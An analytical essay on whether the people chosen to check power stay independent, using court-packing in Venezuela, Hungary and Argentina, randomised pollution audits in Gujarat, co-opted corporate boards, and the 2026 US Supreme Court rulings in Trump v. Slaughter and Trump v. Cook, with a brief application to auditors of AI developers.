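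None of these rulings removed a judge. Two of the three disputed judges died in 2017, and the Sejm elected successors to the same seats for full terms. ČT24's *Polská ústavní krize* reports that in June 2026 the committee of governments that supervises Strasbourg's judgments was still objecting to two irregularly appointed judges on the Tribunal. In March 2026 a Sejm with a majority opposed to Law and Justice elected six judges, and President Karol Nawrocki, whom Law and Justice had backed, agreed to swear in only two of them. In October the Venice Commission, which advises European governments on constitutional law, told him that the president must promptly swear in the judges the Sejm elects, as the Tribunal had told Duda in 2015.

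## Evidence that the choice of checker changes the result

Nobody can observe how a packed court would have decided the same cases with other members, so researchers have estimated the effect of packing by comparing the court with its own past, with courts in other countries, or with the way it treats a different party. The evidence on auditors is better, because researchers in the Indian state of Gujarat could decide by lottery which factories kept choosing their own.

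### Nine years of rulings in Venezuela

Four Venezuelan lawyers, Antonio Canova, Luis Herrera, Rosa Rodríguez and Giuseppe Graterol, reviewed the decisions that the Supreme Tribunal's constitutional, electoral and political-administrative chambers issued between 2005 and 2013. These chambers hear challenges to public authorities. The period began just after the government had filled the 12 new seats. Caracas Chronicles' *Red justice in numbers* (2014) puts the total at 45,474 decisions and reports that the tribunal never ruled against the government.

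The lawyers' own figures don't support so strong a claim. Their association sent them to the UN Human Rights Committee in Un Estado de Derecho's *Informe alternativo al cuarto informe periódico de la República Bolivariana de Venezuela* (2015). For the political-administrative chamber they were:

| Request | Decided | Granted in full or in part | Share granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annul an administrative act | 1,197 | 118 | 10% |
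| Damages from a public body | 363 | 89 | 25% |
| Injunction for a private party against a public body | 966 | 17 | 2% |
| Injunction for a public body against a private party | 100 | 99 | 99% |

People who sued the state won something in 207 of 1,560 final judgments. The injunction figures are more striking, because the same chamber treated requests from the state and requests against it in opposite ways. But the requests may have differed a good deal. A ministry that wants to freeze a contractor's assets may have an easier case than a landowner who wants to halt an expropriation, and may have to meet a lower legal test.

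The constitutional chamber issued 20,798 decisions, and about 9% concerned direct challenges to acts of public authorities. Challengers won at least part of their case in 7% of these, or roughly 130 decisions. Most of the annulled rules came from states and municipalities. The chamber annulled parts of several national laws and two presidential decrees, one on ports and one on the state's legal office. It never found that the president had violated anyone's constitutional rights, and it never annulled a national law that widened the government's powers.

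The best evidence of bias is which cases the state lost. According to Un Estado de Derecho, the political-administrative chamber never ruled against a public body on a subject that a senior official had spoken about in public. This test depends less on the lawyers' own opinions than a list of "important" cases would. Un Estado de Derecho also reports at least 55 cases in which the tribunal gave legal approval to something the executive had announced a few weeks earlier. The governing side won eight of nine cases in the electoral chamber, but nine cases are too few to prove much.

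The count starts in 2005, which is a serious weakness because it leaves no comparable figures for the tribunal before the enlargement, when the electoral chamber had restored the signatures against Chávez. It also has no figures for courts elsewhere, and a 10% success rate against the state would be low in some countries and perhaps unremarkable in others. The lawyers were open critics of the government, and they decided which rulings counted as politically relevant.

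Garoupa, Rosales and Spruk (2025) supply the missing comparison for an earlier period. They study the overhaul of Venezuela's courts that began under the 1999 constitution, when an emergency committee took charge of the judiciary. Their main tool is a synthetic control, a weighted average of other countries chosen to closely match Venezuela before the overhaul. If Venezuela then falls away from that average, the gap is an estimate of the overhaul's effect. They combine this with a difference-in-differences comparison, which subtracts the change over the same years in countries without such an overhaul. They conclude that the overhaul undermined judicial independence. Their method accounts for worldwide trends better than a simple count does, but the outcome is a country's measured level of independence, so the study doesn't show which cases came out differently. Venezuela also had a coup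 attempt and a national oil strike in those years, and a weighted average of calmer countries can't fully account for their effects.

### One tribunal and two assemblies

The opposition's victory in the December 2015 election tested whether deference to elected legislators could explain the tribunal's record. A court that was simply cautious should have deferred to the new Assembly as well.

The tribunal did the opposite. In January 2016 the electoral chamber declared the Assembly in contempt for swearing in three deputies whom the chamber had suspended, and treated the Assembly's acts as void while those deputies sat. In February the constitutional chamber upheld an economic emergency decree that the Assembly had voted down. In March it held that the Assembly could not revisit the last-minute appointments of justices made the previous December. In April it struck down an amnesty law for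 political prisoners within two weeks of its passage. The constitutional chamber had never annulled a national law that widened the government's powers, but it now regularly blocked laws the government opposed.

In late March 2017 the constitutional chamber announced that it would exercise the Assembly's powers itself, or name a body to do so, for as long as the contempt lasted. It withdrew that part of its rulings within days, after protests abroad and an objection from the attorney general, who had until then been a government ally. According to the International Commission of Jurists (2017), the Permanent Council of the Organization of American States called the rulings "an alteration of the constitutional order", and the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights called them a usurpation of the legislature's functions.

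This comparison is more informative than the count because it looks at the same tribunal before and after a different party took control of the Assembly. It is imperfect because thirteen justices were new and the Assembly really had defied a court order by seating the deputies. But the government's allies on the tribunal had issued that order, and neither objection explains why the tribunal stopped deferring to legislators just when the opposition won.

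### Hungarian case law as the judges changed

Szente's *Court-Packing Accomplished* (2023) examines whether the Hungarian Constitutional Court's politically significant decisions from 2010 on changed along with its membership. He proposes three conditions for calling a court biased. One political force must be able to shape its membership alone, the court must depart from its earlier standards in ways that legal argument cannot justify, and its new case law must favour that force in the important cases. He doesn't require the court to side with the government every time, since even a partisan court has a reason to look independent.

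Szente finds that the Constitutional Court still resisted the government while judges elected with cross-party support remained, as its early annulments show. As the government's judges grew in number, the court developed several ways of avoiding conflict, and sometimes simply did not act. After a 2017 law set conditions that the Central European University in Budapest could hardly meet, the court appointed a working group, which it had never done before, and then suspended the case to wait for a ruling from the EU court. The university moved to Vienna. In 2021 the Constitutional Court closed the case on the ground that the law had since changed.

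At other times the court actively helped the government. In 2016 the governing parties, temporarily short of a two-thirds majority in parliament, failed to pass a constitutional amendment against the EU's plan to distribute asylum seekers. The court then announced that it could review EU measures to protect Hungary's "constitutional identity", a concept that Szente says was new to Hungarian constitutional law. That year it also upheld a rule that let Hungarians settled abroad vote by post, while residents who were abroad on election day had to go to an embassy or consulate. Those settled abroad voted mostly for Fidesz. The court reasoned that the protection of the right to vote did not cover how people vote.

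Since 2016 every judge has been a nominee of the governing parties, so the timing fits a selection effect, but one early decision does not. The court annulled the 98% tax on payments to public officials in October 2010, but in May 2011 it accepted retroactive taxation that reached back only to the start of the current tax year. Only two of the ten judges then sitting had been chosen since the election. Szente calls the court intimidated, and parliament had already shown that it would cut the court's powers after losing a case. Threats seem to have influenced judges whom the government had not chosen. The decision may also reflect ordinary legal reasoning, since a tax that reaches back a few months is easier to defend than one that reaches back years.

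Szente does not say how many cases he read or how many the government lost, and readers have to trust his choice of examples and his view of what the law required. His strongest examples are those in which the court did something it had never done for anyone else, such as the working group and the wait for the EU court, because a critic can check them without sharing his opinion of the government.

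### Why success rates mislead

Versteeg reports that in its early years the Hungarian court struck down about a third of the legislation it reviewed. Comparing that share with the share in later years would not isolate the effect of packing the court, because the set of cases changed along with the judges.

The success rate of challenges can hide the effect of packing a court because people stop suing when they expect to lose. Suppose a court hears 100 challenges a year, of which 30 are strong, and upholds all 30. After packing, it upholds only ten of the strong ones, so the success rate falls from 30% to 10%. If the people with weak cases then stop suing, the next year the court hears only the 30 strong cases and again upholds ten. The success rate is now 33%, higher than before the packing, although two-thirds of the people with strong cases lose. The success rate would also leave out the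 applications that Poland's Commissioner for Human Rights withdrew when he could not get a lawful panel.

The government can also change who may sue and about what. Hungary's parliament cut the court's jurisdiction and ended citizens' general right to petition it. After that, only the government, a quarter of the members of parliament, the president of the Kúria, the prosecutor general and the human rights commissioner could ask the court to review a law already in force, and the governing parties had chosen most of these officials. According to Szente, more than 95% of the court's decisions now concern individual complaints about court judgments, and he concludes that the court moved from checking parliament to supervising other judges. Most of that shift would have happened even if no judge had been replaced.

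The new constitution is another complication, because judges who apply a different text should sometimes reach different results. Szente replies that the provisions on basic rights hardly changed, which answers the objection well for rights cases but less well for cases about the structure of government.

Strike-down rates can also understate how much a court has changed. A government that expects its court to agree may pass laws it would not have risked before, so the rate could stay the same even though the court had become more lenient. A count of rulings against the government can include ones that did it no harm. In 2018 the Hungarian court found that a 2011 law cutting disability pensions had violated the European Convention on Human Rights, but it left the law in force and asked parliament to correct it. By then the government had finished reclassifying the pensions, and the decision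 gave no effective remedy to the more than 100,000 people who had lost money.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Companies in many industries hire and pay the auditors who check them. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested what happens when a company can no longer choose its auditor.

Since 1996 certain polluting factories in Gujarat have had to submit a yearly audit to the state's pollution regulator. An audit firm visits three times a year and measures pollutants in the factory's waste water and chimney gases. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its licence. But the factory chose the firm and paid it about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a typical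 textile factory cost around 40,000 to carry out. At that price many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

The researchers worked with the regulator and took all 473 eligible factories in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile plants. They assigned 233 at random to a new system for 2009 and 2010 and left 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept it.
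- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
- Engineers from independent colleges returned unannounced to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year the auditors' pay rose or fell with their accuracy, from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers repeated readings at factories in both groups to check the auditors' reports. Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of factories were within the limit for soot and dust, but the repeat readings showed that 59% were over it. Auditors had placed 73% of the readings in a narrow band just below the limit. Across all pollutants, 56% of the repeat readings met the standard, and the auditors' reports overstated compliance by 29 percentage points.

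The new system cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Treated factories also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the control group's, mostly because of cleaner waste water. The dirtiest factories accounted for nearly all of the drop. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be chance. Duflo and colleagues explain this pattern by noting that the regulator seldom cut off a factory's electricity or threatened closure unless pollution was many times the limit, so a factory slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report.

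The pollution result is less secure than the reporting result because it depends partly on a few control factories with extremely high readings. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the estimated reduction fell to 0.11 standard deviations, though they saw reasons to think the extreme readings were genuine.

Because the four parts were introduced together, the experiment cannot separate the effects of taking the choice of auditor away from the factory, the central fund, the repeat readings, and the accuracy pay. The researchers had too few factories to test each part alone, and they doubted that some would work alone. Randomly assigned auditors who were paid too little would still lack the money to measure anything, and without repeat readings, auditors could simply keep the higher pay. There is weaker evidence on accuracy pay and repeat readings. Reported pollution in the treated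 group rose by about 0.26 standard deviations just when accuracy pay began, and auditors who had recently had a reading repeated became more accurate in their other work.

The experiment helps to separate selection from dependence. Nine audit firms in the first year and 15 in the second worked under both systems at once. These firms reported compliance about 18 percentage points less often in treated factories, a difference that a change in who did the auditing cannot explain. When the researchers compared these firms' reports with the repeat readings, the estimate was still positive but no longer statistically significant, probably because the sample was small.

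In the model d > p × V, an auditor under the old system faced a high p for an honest report, because a factory that disliked the report would hire someone else. The new system removed that risk and made dishonest reports risky instead. In Gujarat, a regulator had the power to impose this system on the factories and punish them for what the auditors found. Designing courts is harder, because a government that controls the legislature usually has nobody above it who can assign its judges.

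### Directors who arrive after the chief executive

A company's board of directors is supposed to supervise the chief executive and dismiss one who performs badly, but chief executives often influence who joins the board. In *Co-opted Boards*, Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2014) measured this influence in large American companies by the share of directors who joined after the chief executive took office, which averaged close to half.

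Coles and his co-authors found that the larger the share of directors who had joined the board after the chief executive took office, the less a company's poor performance raised the chance that the board would dismiss the chief executive. Chief executives were also paid more, without a matching increase in how closely their pay followed performance, and companies invested more. The usual measure of a good board is the share of independent directors, meaning those with no job or significant business at the company. The share of independent directors who had been there before the chief executive predicted supervision better, and those who arrived later behaved much as if they were not independent. Rules on independence leave the same gap as Madison's exception for judges, because they cover a director's ties to the company but not who chose her.

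Nobody assigned these directors at random, so the evidence is weaker than the evidence from Gujarat. A chief executive who does well stays longer, so she sees more directors replaced, and she also deserves dismissal less often. Adjusting for length of service removes part of this problem, but nobody can measure everything that makes a chief executive both secure and influential. The study also cannot distinguish directors who share the chief executive's opinions from directors who feel they owe her something.

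### Appointees who rule against their appointers

Appointees do not always side with the person who appointed them. In July 1974 the US Supreme Court ruled by eight votes to none that President Richard Nixon had to hand over the White House tapes. Three of the eight were his appointees, including Chief Justice Warren Burger, who wrote the opinion. A fourth, William Rehnquist, did not take part. Nixon could not remove any of them, and his political support was already collapsing, so a ruling in his favour would have earned them little.

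Caracas Chronicles' *How Independent is Venezuela's Supreme Tribunal of Justice?* (2024) explains that many justices on the tribunal of 2000 owed their loyalty to Luis Miquelena, then Chávez's closest political ally. When Miquelena turned against Chávez after the killings of 11 April 2002, so did they. The justices who defied the president may therefore have been following a different patron. Their defection is evidence that appointment creates personal ties, and it helps explain why the government chose justices more carefully in December 2004.

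Both examples count against any claim that choosing the members settles the outcome. They are still compatible with a large average effect, since a government can lose a few votes and win nearly every case that matters to it. A court's agreement with the government doesn't by itself prove that appointments changed the result, since a government whose laws were all lawful would win every case before an independent court.

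### Packing without democratic decay

Even if packing makes a court more obedient, the damage to democracy may be limited. *Court-packing and democratic decay* (Garcia Holgado and Sánchez Urribarri, 2023) compares Menem's Argentina with Venezuela under Chávez and Maduro, using interviews, court rulings, memoirs and press reports. Both governments enlarged their highest courts to gain a friendly majority, but Argentina remained a democracy while Venezuela became an autocracy.

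Garcia Holgado and Sánchez Urribarri explain the difference between Argentina and Venezuela by what the leaders wanted. Menem wanted fast approval for privatisation and other market reforms, which they call policy-driven packing. Chávez and Maduro wanted to remove limits on the executive in general, which they call regime-driven packing. Argentina also had an informal custom, dating from 1947, that a new president could reshape the Supreme Court, and Menem asked a journalist why he should be the only president in fifty years without a court of his own. They accept that packing reduced judicial independence in both countries, but they object to inferring a failing democracy from a weaker court.

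The objection is right that decay does not always follow, since one clear case is enough to show this. The explanation from motives is less convincing, because nobody can observe a leader's aims directly and it is easy to infer them from what happened later. Aims also change, and a president who later wants to stay in office can equally use a court packed to approve privatisations. Menem did want a second consecutive term, which the constitution prohibited, and he needed a deal with the main opposition party to amend it in 1994. Strong opponents outside the court may have protected Argentine democracy at least as much as his modest plans did.

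Two countries are too few to show how often packing leads to decay, but the comparison suggests that the danger of packing depends on which other checks still work. Venezuela enlarged its court in 2004, and a year later the opposition boycotted an election, which left the government with no opponents in the Assembly either.

### Who hires the auditor of an AI developer

Illinois's SB 315 and the accord that President Trump and six technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026 both provide for outside audits of companies that build advanced AI. The Associated Press described the accord as a promise to "self-police". The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so each company that signs chooses and pays its own auditor unless it agrees not to. If developers in Illinois also hire and pay their own auditors, as companies do in almost every audit market, those auditors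 will be in the same position as Gujarat's were before the experiment. Rules on auditors' qualifications and licences would not be enough, because Gujarat had such rules when 29% of its auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

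## The American argument over the president's power to remove officials

The US Constitution sets out how senior officers are appointed, but the only way it gives to remove them is impeachment. Congress may waive Senate consent for "inferior officers", who work under someone more senior, and let the president, a court or the head of a department appoint them. Impeachment covers serious wrongdoing, and nobody at the Constitutional Convention of 1787 discussed any other kind of removal. Somebody has to be able to dismiss a Treasury secretary who is merely bad at the job, and Americans have disagreed since 1789 about who may do it and whether Congress may set conditions.

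Under unitary executive theory, the Constitution gives the president control over everyone who exercises executive power, including the power to remove them. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court adopted much of the theory by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter*, which concerned the dismissal of trade commissioner Rebecca Slaughter.

### The debate of 1789

The First Congress faced the question of removal when it created a Department of Foreign Affairs. Members of the House took four positions. Some thought the Senate had to consent to a dismissal because it had consented to the appointment. Others thought Congress could decide who should have the power. A few thought impeachment was the only way to remove an officer. Madison argued that removal was part of "the executive power", which the Constitution gives to the president, and that Congress had no right to reduce it.

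Madison argued that letting the president dismiss officers would make government responsible. It would preserve "the chain of dependence," he said, with officers of every rank depending on the president, and the president on the community.

The bill originally provided that the secretary would "be removable by the President". Madison's side defended those words at first, then decided that they made it look as if Congress were granting the power. The House deleted them and instead specified who would keep the department's papers whenever the president removed the secretary. Congress used similar wording for the departments of War and the Treasury.

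Lawyers call this outcome the Decision of 1789. It clearly rejected a role for the Senate in dismissals, but lawyers dispute whether it settled anything more. In the Supreme Court's majority opinion in *Slaughter*, Chief Justice John Roberts reasons that if the removal power comes from the Constitution, Congress cannot limit it, just as it cannot limit the power to pardon. Justice Sonia Sotomayor replies in dissent that no version of the bill concerned limits on the president's reasons for dismissing someone. She cites a 2006 article by the law professor Saikrishna Prakash, which concluded that the Decision did not deny Congress the authority to modify the removal power. The majority relies on Prakash's later work.

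Roberts is right about what Madison believed, but Sotomayor seems right about what the House decided. The final wording assumed that the president could remove the secretary, and members could accept that wording without agreeing on where the power came from or whether a later Congress could restrict it.

### From the Tenure of Office Act to *Humphrey's Executor*

Presidents removed officers freely for most of the next 78 years. Andrew Jackson dismissed hundreds for personal and partisan reasons. In 1835 Senator Daniel Webster argued that Congress could regulate dismissals, but his attempt to pass such a law failed, and by 1850 he was describing the president's power as settled.

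In 1867 Congress passed the Tenure of Office Act over President Andrew Johnson's veto. It required the Senate's consent to dismiss most officers, because the Republican majority did not trust Johnson to keep the officials who were carrying out its policies after the Civil War. When he tried to dismiss his secretary of war, the House impeached him, and the Senate came within one vote of convicting him. Johnson's successor, Ulysses Grant, was no friend of his but also wanted the law repealed. He asked what faith a president could put in officials forced upon him.

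Congress repealed the act in 1887. That year it also created the Interstate Commerce Commission to regulate the railways, and allowed the president to remove the five commissioners only for the same three faults later listed in the Federal Trade Commission's statute. Congress thus gave up its vote on most dismissals and began to restrict the president's reasons for them.

*Myers v. United States* (1926) concerned an 1876 law, left over from the older approach, that required the Senate's consent to dismiss certain postmasters. President Woodrow Wilson had dismissed the postmaster of Portland, Oregon, without that consent, and the postmaster sued for his pay. Chief Justice William Howard Taft, a former president, held that the law was unconstitutional. He reasoned that the president cannot carry out the laws alone, so he must be able to choose the people who act for him and dismiss those for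 whom he can no longer be responsible. This reasoning was broad enough to threaten for-cause protection too, although the postmaster's job did not have it.

Nine years later the Court considered for-cause protection in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935). Franklin Roosevelt had dismissed William Humphrey, a conservative member of the Federal Trade Commission, without citing any of the faults the statute listed as grounds for removal. Humphrey died, and his executor sued for his back pay. All nine justices ruled against Roosevelt. Justice George Sutherland wrote that the commission filled in the details of laws and heard cases, so it acted "quasi-legislatively" and "quasi-judicially" and used no executive power. He also described the dependence effect, writing that nobody who holds an office at another's pleasure can be relied on to resist that person's will.

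Rexford Tugwell, a former Roosevelt adviser, later suggested that this ruling, more than the others of 1935, may have provoked the plan to add justices to the Court. Congress made use of the ruling within weeks, when the House rewrote the bill for the National Labor Relations Board, which hears disputes between employers and workers, to include the same protection against removal. Dozens of agencies eventually had similar protection.

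### How the Court narrowed the exception

The weak point of *Humphrey's Executor* was its claim that the Federal Trade Commission had no executive power. Even in 1935 the commission could investigate companies and bring cases against them. The Court later held that suing to enforce the law is an executive task (1976) and that an agency uses executive power when it writes binding rules under a statute (1983). In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) it held that Congress may not keep for itself the power to remove an officer who carries out the law, except by impeachment.

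*Morrison v. Olson* (1988) nevertheless upheld a removal protection, by seven votes to one. The case concerned the independent counsel, a prosecutor whom judges appointed to investigate senior executive officials and whom the attorney general could dismiss only for good cause. The Court stopped relying on Sutherland's categories and asked instead whether the restriction kept the president from performing his constitutional duties. It concluded that the restriction did not, because the counsel had a limited task and the attorney general could still dismiss one who misbehaved. Justice Antonin Scalia, the only dissenter, argued that prosecution is an executive power and that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president. His dissent became a central text for supporters of unitary executive theory.

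The Court moved towards Scalia's view in two decisions, each by five votes to four. *Free Enterprise Fund* (2010) concerned a board that supervises the auditors of public companies. The Securities and Exchange Commission could remove the board's members only for cause, and the justices assumed that the president could remove the commissioners only for cause. The Court allowed one layer of protection but not two, because with two the president could neither dismiss a bad board member nor dismiss a commissioner merely for disagreeing with him about whether the member was bad.

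*Seila Law* (2020) struck down the protection against removal at will for the single director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. The Court now treated removal at will as the general rule, with exceptions for expert commissions that lack substantial executive power and for inferior officers with limited duties. It reasoned that a lone director with wide powers and a five-year term answered to no elected official. Roberts wrote then that Congress could solve the problem by making the bureau a multimember commission. Sotomayor quoted this six years later, when Roberts struck down the same protection for members of such a commission.

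### The majority's argument in *Slaughter*

Roberts begins with the framers' choice of a single president. Most state governors in 1787 could act only with a council's consent, and the framers thought that such councils hid who was to blame. The Constitution therefore gives the executive power to one person, who needs officers to help him use it. Roberts infers that these officers use only the president's power. If they could use it against his wishes, he would in effect be governing with a council, and voters would not know whom to punish for a bad decision. Roberts concludes that the president must be able to dismiss officers at will.

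On this reasoning, the Federal Trade Commission was an easy case. It administers about 80 statutes, writes binding rules, decides cases itself and sues in the federal courts. In 2025 one of those courts entered a $2.5 billion judgment against Amazon in a case the commission had brought. Roberts wrote that *Humphrey's Executor* now protects only bodies with no executive power, and that the Court overruled whatever else remained of it.

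Slaughter's lawyers proposed that courts should ask whether a limit on removal was reasonable. Roberts answered that this test would hardly limit Congress. Under it, he wrote, Congress could take over the Environmental Protection Agency, the departments of Commerce, Education and Health, and most of the Department of Justice. He also saw no reason why Congress would have to leave the president any say in dismissals.

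He gave another answer to the claim that Congress had relied on the old rule for 90 years. He argued that independent agencies are independent only of the president. Congress still controls their budgets and powers, so an agency that doesn't have to please the president will tend to please Congress. He supported this with an article that Justice Elena Kagan, one of the dissenters, wrote in 2001 when she was a law professor.

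The majority's case is strongest against Sutherland's reasoning, which hardly anyone now defends. It is also strong where an officer makes policy for which voters blame the president. When Trump took office in January 2025, three of the five trade commissioners were Democrats, and a president elected to change competition policy has a fair complaint if the other party can block him. Roberts's attack on the reasonableness test has some force too. Sotomayor answers that Congress has not tried to seize whole departments in nearly a century, but its past restraint does not prevent it from trying. Her better answer is the test from *Morrison*, which would let a court strike down any restriction that kept the president from doing his own job. That test is vague, but courts often apply vague tests.

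The argument is weaker where it moves from a power to dismiss to a power to dismiss at will. For-cause protection let the president dismiss a commissioner who neglected her duties or broke the law, but not one who lawfully enforced the statute in a way he disliked. This limit prevents him from carrying out the laws only if doing so requires officials to follow his policy wherever the statute leaves a choice, which the majority mostly assumes. The link to voters is also looser than Roberts suggests, because a voter has one vote for president to judge everything the government does, and a president in his second term, as Trump was, can't be elected again.

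### The dissent and the historians

Sotomayor, joined by Kagan and Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, argued that the Constitution leaves the question to Congress and the president. Its text gives Congress the power to create offices and does not mention dismissal by the president. Jefferson thought that whoever may appoint may remove, but the president needs the Senate's consent to appoint senior officers, so that principle would not let him remove them alone. She wrote that the president's duty to "take care" that the laws are faithfully executed is not a grant of power.

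Her historical argument draws on research published mostly since *Seila Law*. In England, Parliament often restricted the Crown's power to dismiss even high officers, so the "executive power" that the framers knew did not obviously include a right to dismiss officers that the legislature could not limit. The legal scholars Jane Manners and Lev Menand found that lawyers of the founding era understood a fixed term to bar removal before it ended. An 1820 law fits their reading, because it gave many officials four-year terms "but" made them removable at pleasure, a clause Congress would hardly have needed if such officials were already removable at pleasure. Jed Shugerman, a legal historian, argues that the House's wording in 1789 was deliberately ambiguous.

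Sotomayor also pointed to boards that the First Congress created. One was the Sinking Fund Commission, which managed the national debt and consisted of three cabinet members, the vice president and the chief justice. The president could not dismiss the vice president or the chief justice from those offices. Roberts replied that the president could have removed them from the commission, though nobody has found a case in which a president did. The example gives Sotomayor rather weak support in any case, because the three cabinet members were a majority and the president could fire them at will.

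The two sides also dispute Hamilton's prediction in *The Federalist 77* that the Senate would have a say in dismissals. Roberts suggested that Hamilton's word "displace" may have meant "replace", and noted that by 1793 Hamilton was describing removal as part of the president's executive power. Sotomayor answered that Joseph Story, a Supreme Court justice, had understood Hamilton to mean removal in his 1833 commentary. Story was only a generation away from the debate, and his reading seems more natural. But Hamilton's change of mind does little to help the dissent, because the view that removal required the Senate's consent had lost by then.

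The dissent is most persuasive as a case for restraint. If the founders disagreed, and a dozen or more later presidents signed laws that protected commissioners, the Court had little reason to impose one answer. Roberts replied that long practice can't make an unconstitutional arrangement valid. In 1983 the Court had struck down the legislative veto, which let Congress cancel executive decisions without passing a law, although nearly 300 provisions contained it. Sotomayor distinguished that case on the ground that the veto broke explicit rules for passing laws, whereas no clause mentions a presidential power of removal. I think she has the stronger argument if the text doesn't address removal, but Roberts would say that the words "executive power" already include it, which was also in dispute in 1789.

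Her historical case has a gap, though, because before 1887 almost no law protected officials from removal the way the Federal Trade Commission Act did. Abraham Lincoln signed one that limited the removal of the official who supervised national banks, but Congress dropped the limit a year later. She also defended the result of *Humphrey's Executor* much more than its reasoning, and admitted only in a footnote that Sutherland had denied the commission any executive power.

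What happened to the commission supports her worry about partisan control. By law, no more than three of its five members may belong to one party. After the Democratic chair resigned, as is customary, two Democrats and two Republicans remained. With n = 4 and f = 2, the hostile lead was zero, so the president needed to empty only one seat to gain control. He emptied both Democratic seats, leaving no Democrat to dissent. When the Court ruled 15 months later, the commission had two members. The party limit was still law, but it does not require a president to appoint anyone from the other party.

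### A warning from within the majority

Justice Neil Gorsuch joined Roberts's opinion but wrote separately about its effects. Congress had given agencies power to write rules and decide cases as well as enforce laws, perhaps only because it thought their leaders were independent. The president now controls those powers too. Gorsuch was especially concerned that a president could use them together. He wrote that a company out of favour with the White House might survive one agency's investigation, then face a hostile rule from another and a hearing before a third.

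Gorsuch also explained why Congress can't easily respond. It could grant the powers with a simple majority and the president's signature, but taking them back would probably require two-thirds of both houses, because a president is likely to veto the loss of his own authority. Gorsuch wants the courts to limit how much law-making Congress may delegate. Sotomayor called the same result a bait and switch, since Congress had relied on a rule that the Court had approved for decades.

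The Supreme Court usually strikes out an invalid removal clause and leaves the rest of the statute in force, and the majority noted that nobody had asked it to do otherwise here. This practice preserves most of what Congress enacted, but Congress had granted the power in exchange for independence, and the Court removed the independence and left the power in place. Gorsuch's remedy might correct this in time, but that would depend on future cases and on colleagues who have often hesitated to use it.

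### Why the Federal Reserve was different

On the same day, the Court ruled five to four that Lisa Cook could stay on the board of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, while she fought her dismissal. Governors serve staggered 14-year terms, and the president may remove them only "for cause". In August 2025 another official accused Cook of having committed mortgage fraud before she took office, and Trump announced that he was removing her. Her term ran until 2038, according to the Supreme Court's opinion in *Trump v. Cook*.

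The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) sets out three holdings:

- Courts may review the president's claim that he has cause, and may keep a governor in office while they do so.
- The president must first tell the governor the charges and let her answer them, perhaps only in writing.
- The protection itself is constitutional, although the government had not disputed this.

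The Court did not decide whether Trump had cause to dismiss Cook. It rejected his lawyers' definition, which would have covered any concern about her conduct or fitness, and her lawyers' definition, which would have limited cause to the faults listed in other statutes. Whether a cause is sufficient will depend partly on how serious the alleged misconduct was and how closely it relates to a governor's duties. In the model d > p × V, the hearing and judicial review keep p low even for a governor whom the president wants to punish for her vote on interest rates.

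Roberts wrote both opinions and based the exception on history. Congress chartered the First Bank of the United States in 1791 and the Second Bank in 1816, and both influenced the money supply without being under the president's full control. Roberts concluded that the founders wanted monetary policy kept away from politics and that the Federal Reserve continues their tradition. The Court had signaled this exception 13 months earlier, in an order allowing the dismissal of two officials from other agencies. In that order, reprinted by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), the Court called the Federal Reserve a "uniquely structured, quasi-private entity".

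The comparison with the early banks has some merit, since few other modern agencies so closely resemble an institution from the founders' time. But it is weak on removal. The First Bank's directors answered only to private shareholders. The Second Bank had 25 directors, and the president could remove only the five he appointed. The president appoints all seven governors of the Federal Reserve, so their closest counterparts at the Second Bank are the five directors he could remove. The regional reserve banks do have private owners, but the board that supervises them is a public body.

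Besides setting monetary policy, the Federal Reserve Board regulates commercial banks and can seek penalties of up to $1 million a day. Roberts wrote in *Slaughter* that an agency uses executive power when it enforces a law against private parties, and by that standard the board uses a good deal of it. Congress could perhaps meet the objection by moving bank regulation to an agency under the president's control. The Court didn't require this, and Sotomayor asked what would happen if Congress gave the Federal Reserve new tasks that the early banks never had.

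The practical reason for the exception is easier to accept. A president who can dismiss central bankers may push for low interest rates before an election and leave the inflation to his successor, and investors know this. The Court published both decisions online at the same moment to spare markets half an hour of uncertainty, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roberts threads the needle on executive power* (2026). But the majority in *Slaughter* gave no weight to similar arguments about nuclear safety or dangerous products.

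Only Roberts and Justice Brett Kavanaugh joined the majority in both cases. The three dissenters in *Slaughter* would protect both agencies. Justice Clarence Thomas would have applied *Slaughter* to the Federal Reserve if he had reached the question, and Justice Amy Coney Barrett saw "serious tension" between the two rulings. *John Roberts* (2026), an opinion piece supporting *Slaughter* in the online magazine The Federalist (unrelated to the essays of 1788), notes that the Court's reasoning in *Cook* drops the Decision of 1789 and *Myers* and relies instead on a history of central banking. Exempting the Federal Reserve is sensible policy, but the exemption does not follow from the principle that the Court announced in *Slaughter* the same morning.

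### What *Slaughter* left open

The ruling directly covered only one agency. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) expects that members of dozens of similar commissions now probably serve at the president's pleasure, but several questions remain:

- **Specialised courts.** The Court put off the question of judges outside the ordinary federal judiciary, such as those of the Tax Court. Sotomayor asked why they should differ, since the majority treats the deciding of cases by executive agencies as executive power.
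- **Boards that mainly decide cases.** The Merit Systems Protection Board hears appeals from dismissed civil servants. It might resemble a court or a commission, depending on which of its tasks a judge emphasises.
- **Inferior officers.** An 1886 ruling lets Congress protect officers whom a department head appoints. The Court didn't overrule it, but the government's lawyer did not deny that the logic of his argument reached them.
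- **Career civil servants.** Many of them also use some executive power, and the majority quoted Madison's statement that the chain must reach the lowest officers.
- **Bodies without executive power.** Congress may still create independent bodies to help it gather information, though the Court did not say where executive power begins.
- **Reinstatement.** Cook kept her post during her case, whereas the Court had let Trump keep Slaughter out of hers. It's unclear how often other officers can expect Cook's treatment.

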